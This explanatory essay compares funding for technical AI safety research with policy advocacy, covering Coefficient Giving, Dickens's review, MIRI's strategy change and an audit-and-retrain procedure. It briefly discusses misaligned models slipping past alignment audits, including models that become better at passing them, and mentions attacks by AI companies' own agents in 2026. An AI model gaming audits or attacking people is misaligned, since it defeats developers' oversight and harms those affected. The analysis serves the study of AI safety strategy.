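Coefficient Giving funds both technical and strategic work, but outsiders can't calculate how it divides its money between them because neither document gives a total for policy. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited bids for work on law, international coordination, strategic analysis and "technical AI governance". An engineer designing hardware to verify a treaty could therefore receive governance money, but would count as technical if people were classified by skill.

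Its largest AI safety grant so far is for technical work: $160 million, approved in 2026, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about 24 times what the whole field spent in 2016, by Farquhar's estimate. Longview, another funder, directed over $60 million in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

### Dickens's case for advocacy

In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap* (2025), Michael Dickens argues for putting more effort into advocacy, such as talking to policymakers about existential risk and drafting legislation. The think tank Rethink Priorities had commissioned him to look for neglected projects across AI safety. He had three months and no background in policy, so he narrowed the search to advocacy and AI's effects on animals before looking for projects. His review therefore explains why he favours advocacy but doesn't compare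 the best advocacy projects with the best technical ones. He doubted that he would have recommended any alignment research even if he had investigated it.

Among other things, he assumes that misalignment could cause human extinction and that people can, in principle, estimate how much good a project does per dollar. He also thinks advanced AI will probably arrive soon. That counts against policy research, since there may not be time to spend 10 or 20 years building a consensus before campaigning for it.

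Dickens argues mainly that advocacy is neglected. Companies and philanthropists pay for a lot of technical research, while companies spend most of their policy money opposing safety rules. Within policy, research gets far more money than advocacy. He cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate.

To get from neglect to value, we need to know how quickly returns diminish. When discussing animals, Dickens suggests that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the amount already invested. If so, the next dollar in a field is worth

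*a* / *x*,

where *x* is what the field already spends and *a* measures how much good a given percentage increase would do. If advocacy gets a tenth as much as technical research, the next dollar does more good in advocacy unless a 1% increase in technical research is worth more than ten times a 1% increase in advocacy.

The strength of this argument depends on the ratio, which nobody has measured well. Rethink Priorities, summarising the review, reports "quick estimates" that put funding for communication and advocacy below 10% of funding for research. Dickens says he made no serious attempt to estimate the amounts. Staff counts, a rough substitute for funding, showed nearly eight technical workers for every worker at an advocacy organisation, but only about 1.3 for every non-technical worker. Neglect is therefore a fairly good reason to favour advocacy over technical research, but a weak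 reason to favour non-technical work in general.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* gives a related reason to move charitable money out of technical work. If AI develops gradually, unsafe systems will cause expensive failures, and customers or regulators will force companies to fix them. Companies and governments would then spend so much on safety that a charity's contribution would make little difference. This argument is strongest if there is plenty of time, whereas Dickens's case against slow policy research is strongest if there is very little, so anyone who uses both should say how likely each scenario is. Even in the gradual scenario, some technical work could remain neglected, because companies have less reason to pay for research on dangers that haven't yet caused visible trouble.

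Dickens thinks both technical research and policy will probably fail to prevent extinction, but he is more optimistic about policy. He argues that researchers know enough about alignment to be fairly confident they are nowhere near solving it, while it's less clear what it would take to pass good laws. He points out that safety regulation is popular with the American public, and that California's SB 1047 failed only because the governor vetoed it. This is encouraging, but a law that can pass isn't necessarily strong enough to prevent extinction, and the worldwide moratorium Dickens favours would be much harder to achieve than a state law.

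Dickens thinks advocacy milder than protest is unlikely to backfire by reducing public support. He has no direct evidence for this, but infers it from his earlier research, which found that peaceful protests increased support. He also doesn't worry much about weak laws, because legislators can strengthen them, and a brief look at historical cases suggested to him that weak regulation leads to stronger regulation more often than not. But he admits that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why. Research on public protests is also a poor guide to private conversations with officials, where one careless warning might encourage a government to race. Dickens thinks past advocates increased the risk by telling people how important AI was, which encouraged them to build it.

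### MIRI changes course

MIRI has changed direction several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It later concentrated on building a community, then on the theory of rational agents, and in 2017 it began a new programme with more engineering. In 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

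In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. In its *Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) said more bluntly that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

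MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. The institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful about agreements between governments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made dangerous AI seem closer. The public response to warnings had also surprised them. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

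MIRI thought its new plan was "very unlikely" to succeed, but that its other options were even less likely to. MIRI was comparing the options on their merits, and a plan that will probably fail can still be the best one available. The comparison depends, however, on MIRI's judgement of how difficult alignment is. In the discussion that followed, one defender who spoke for MIRI agreed that they would be much less keen on government intervention without that premise.

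Several critics disputed that premise. One argued that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The critic compared this to physics in the late nineteenth century, when physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and then Einstein made rapid progress by dropping it. The critic proposed supporting more people with different ideas, and feared that a general move towards policy would leave too few of them.

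Another critic thought MIRI had once been too confident that it could solve alignment quickly and was now too confident in the opposite direction. This critic put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of catastrophe even if alignment succeeded also at 50%. That leaves a 25% chance of a good outcome, and the critic thought these risks more than justified something like a pause. So people can support slowing AI down without believing that technical work is hopeless. On these estimates, lowering either risk by 10 percentage points would raise the chance of a good outcome by 5 points.

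MIRI's staff also disagreed with one another. Lisa Thiergart, who was one of them, accepted a short campaign for regulation but thought the institute's real strength was research. She wanted it to work on safety standards and on technical evidence that would persuade government scientists and AI companies. She thought influencing companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. The voluntary pauses of 2026 fit that forecast fairly well, since no law required them. But they followed attacks by the companies' own AI agents, so we can't conclude that technical arguments caused them.

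Some readers worried that if alignment research appeared to succeed over the next few years, the announcement would damage MIRI's credibility and might damage that of other people calling for a pause. MIRI's defender replied that it didn't need to convince officials that alignment would take generations, because they could more easily verify that nobody had solved the problem and that experts disagreed about how to solve it. Other critics said that MIRI had demoralised young researchers who might have made progress. That would be a real harm, but if MIRI was right about the difficulty, hiding its opinion would have wasted those researchers' time.

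Replying to a question from Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications team said that MIRI had a new technical governance team and did much less alignment research than before. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) had enough money in reserve for about two more years. The new direction led to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the 2025 comparison of geopolitical futures. Dickens considers it the closest thing he has seen to a plan for laws that would be enough to prevent extinction, though he notes that it offers research questions rather than policies.

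### The case for putting technical work first

Coefficient Giving drew a more hopeful conclusion from the rapid progress that alarmed MIRI. In its letter, chief executive Alexander Berger explains that by early 2025 more capable models had made safety experiments more practical. The field now had enough useful lines of research but lacked money and trained people, and money can help with both. Coefficient Giving invited proposals and made more than 200 technical grants that year. Amodei's claim that models had become a "gold mine" for safety researchers rests on the same observation.

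Some supporters of technical work add that policy careers do good only if engineers eventually solve alignment. Since a halt to AI development would leave alignment unsolved, this is a good argument against abandoning technical research, but it doesn't show which kind of work should get the next dollar. Policies also don't all depend on a technical solution in the same way, since governments can affect who controls AI or ban some systems altogether.

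The most developed version of the technical case doesn't assume that anybody will fully solve alignment. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a procedure in which developers audit a model's alignment in several ways during training, such as inspecting its internal workings and testing it outside the usual conversation with a user. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the probable cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again until the model appears well aligned. If the model keeps failing in the same ways, they change their plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.

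How well this would work depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the audits catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and that the developer retrains until a model passes.

| Chance that each attempt produces a misaligned model | Average number of attempts before one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
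|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 47% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91% |

If alignment is only moderately hard, even obviously flawed audits can make a developer much safer. If it's as hard as MIRI believes, a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will usually end up with a misaligned model that the audits missed. The table assumes that the developer learns nothing between attempts. Learning might produce better models, or only models that are better at passing the audits.

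A developer that has failed eight consecutive audits has good reason to think it is in the bottom row. In that case the procedure's last step, changing plans, matters more than the audits. But a company in a close race would be under great pressure to keep trying until something passed. So even this largely technical plan depends on developers holding back when alignment is hardest, and a law or agreement could help ensure that they do.

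MIRI and the optimists therefore disagree about a factual question that further research can help answer. If new training methods keep working as models become more capable, the top row becomes more plausible. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiment reduced ten known faults, but they had tests for all ten. MIRI is more worried about faults that appear only in systems smarter than the people testing them, and success with today's models is weak evidence about those faults.

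Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and supports work that looks useful in many possible futures. It is large enough to support several approaches at once, while a small organisation like MIRI has to choose among them.

### Personal fit, training places and large grants

People also choose their work for reasons that would apply even if the other kind did more good. Dickens passed over technical research partly because he wasn't in a good position to judge which topics were underfunded. That was a sensible way to decide what to review, but it doesn't give a donor with different knowledge a reason to do the same. Thiergart's point about MIRI's strengths is another such reason. A supporter who replied to MIRI (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge could move to policy and outreach, which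 might need different skills.

Personal fit can outweigh a difference between the fields. Suppose policy work does twice as much good per person as technical work on average, but a particular engineer would be only a third as good at it as a typical policy worker. In policy, the engineer would do two thirds as much good as an average technical researcher does, so they should probably stay in technical work, but a funder who can hire anybody should still support policy.

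The number of people on each side also reflects the training available. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a $250,000 grant to a student summer programme that later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). The first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year with around 100 places in each, accepts 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has built a smaller equivalent for governance, and reports that a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships in 2025. The training pipeline that Farquhar found missing now exists, but when a programme turns away more than nine in ten applicants, the size of the field reflects how many places funders have paid for more than what people want to do.

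Grant size can also favour technical work. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its giving, so it has a reason to prefer organisations that can use a lot of money at once. Technical groups can often do this by buying computing power. Coefficient Giving's governance grants typically range from $200,000 to $2 million a year and last one or two years. At the top of that range, a grant totals $4 million, so it would take 40 to match the $160 million for Resolution. Large grants also fund work other than alignment research. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and publishes data on it, is due to receive $68 million over three years.

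Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years working on big-picture questions about AI at Coefficient Giving, all left in 2025. In his letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger welcomes the fact that other organisations can now employ such people, but says there is a growing need for researchers who can turn their ideas into decisions about grants. His example is the large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a plan for funding that work. Because Coefficient Giving has more than $1 billion to commit in a year, even modestly better plans would redirect a great deal of work.
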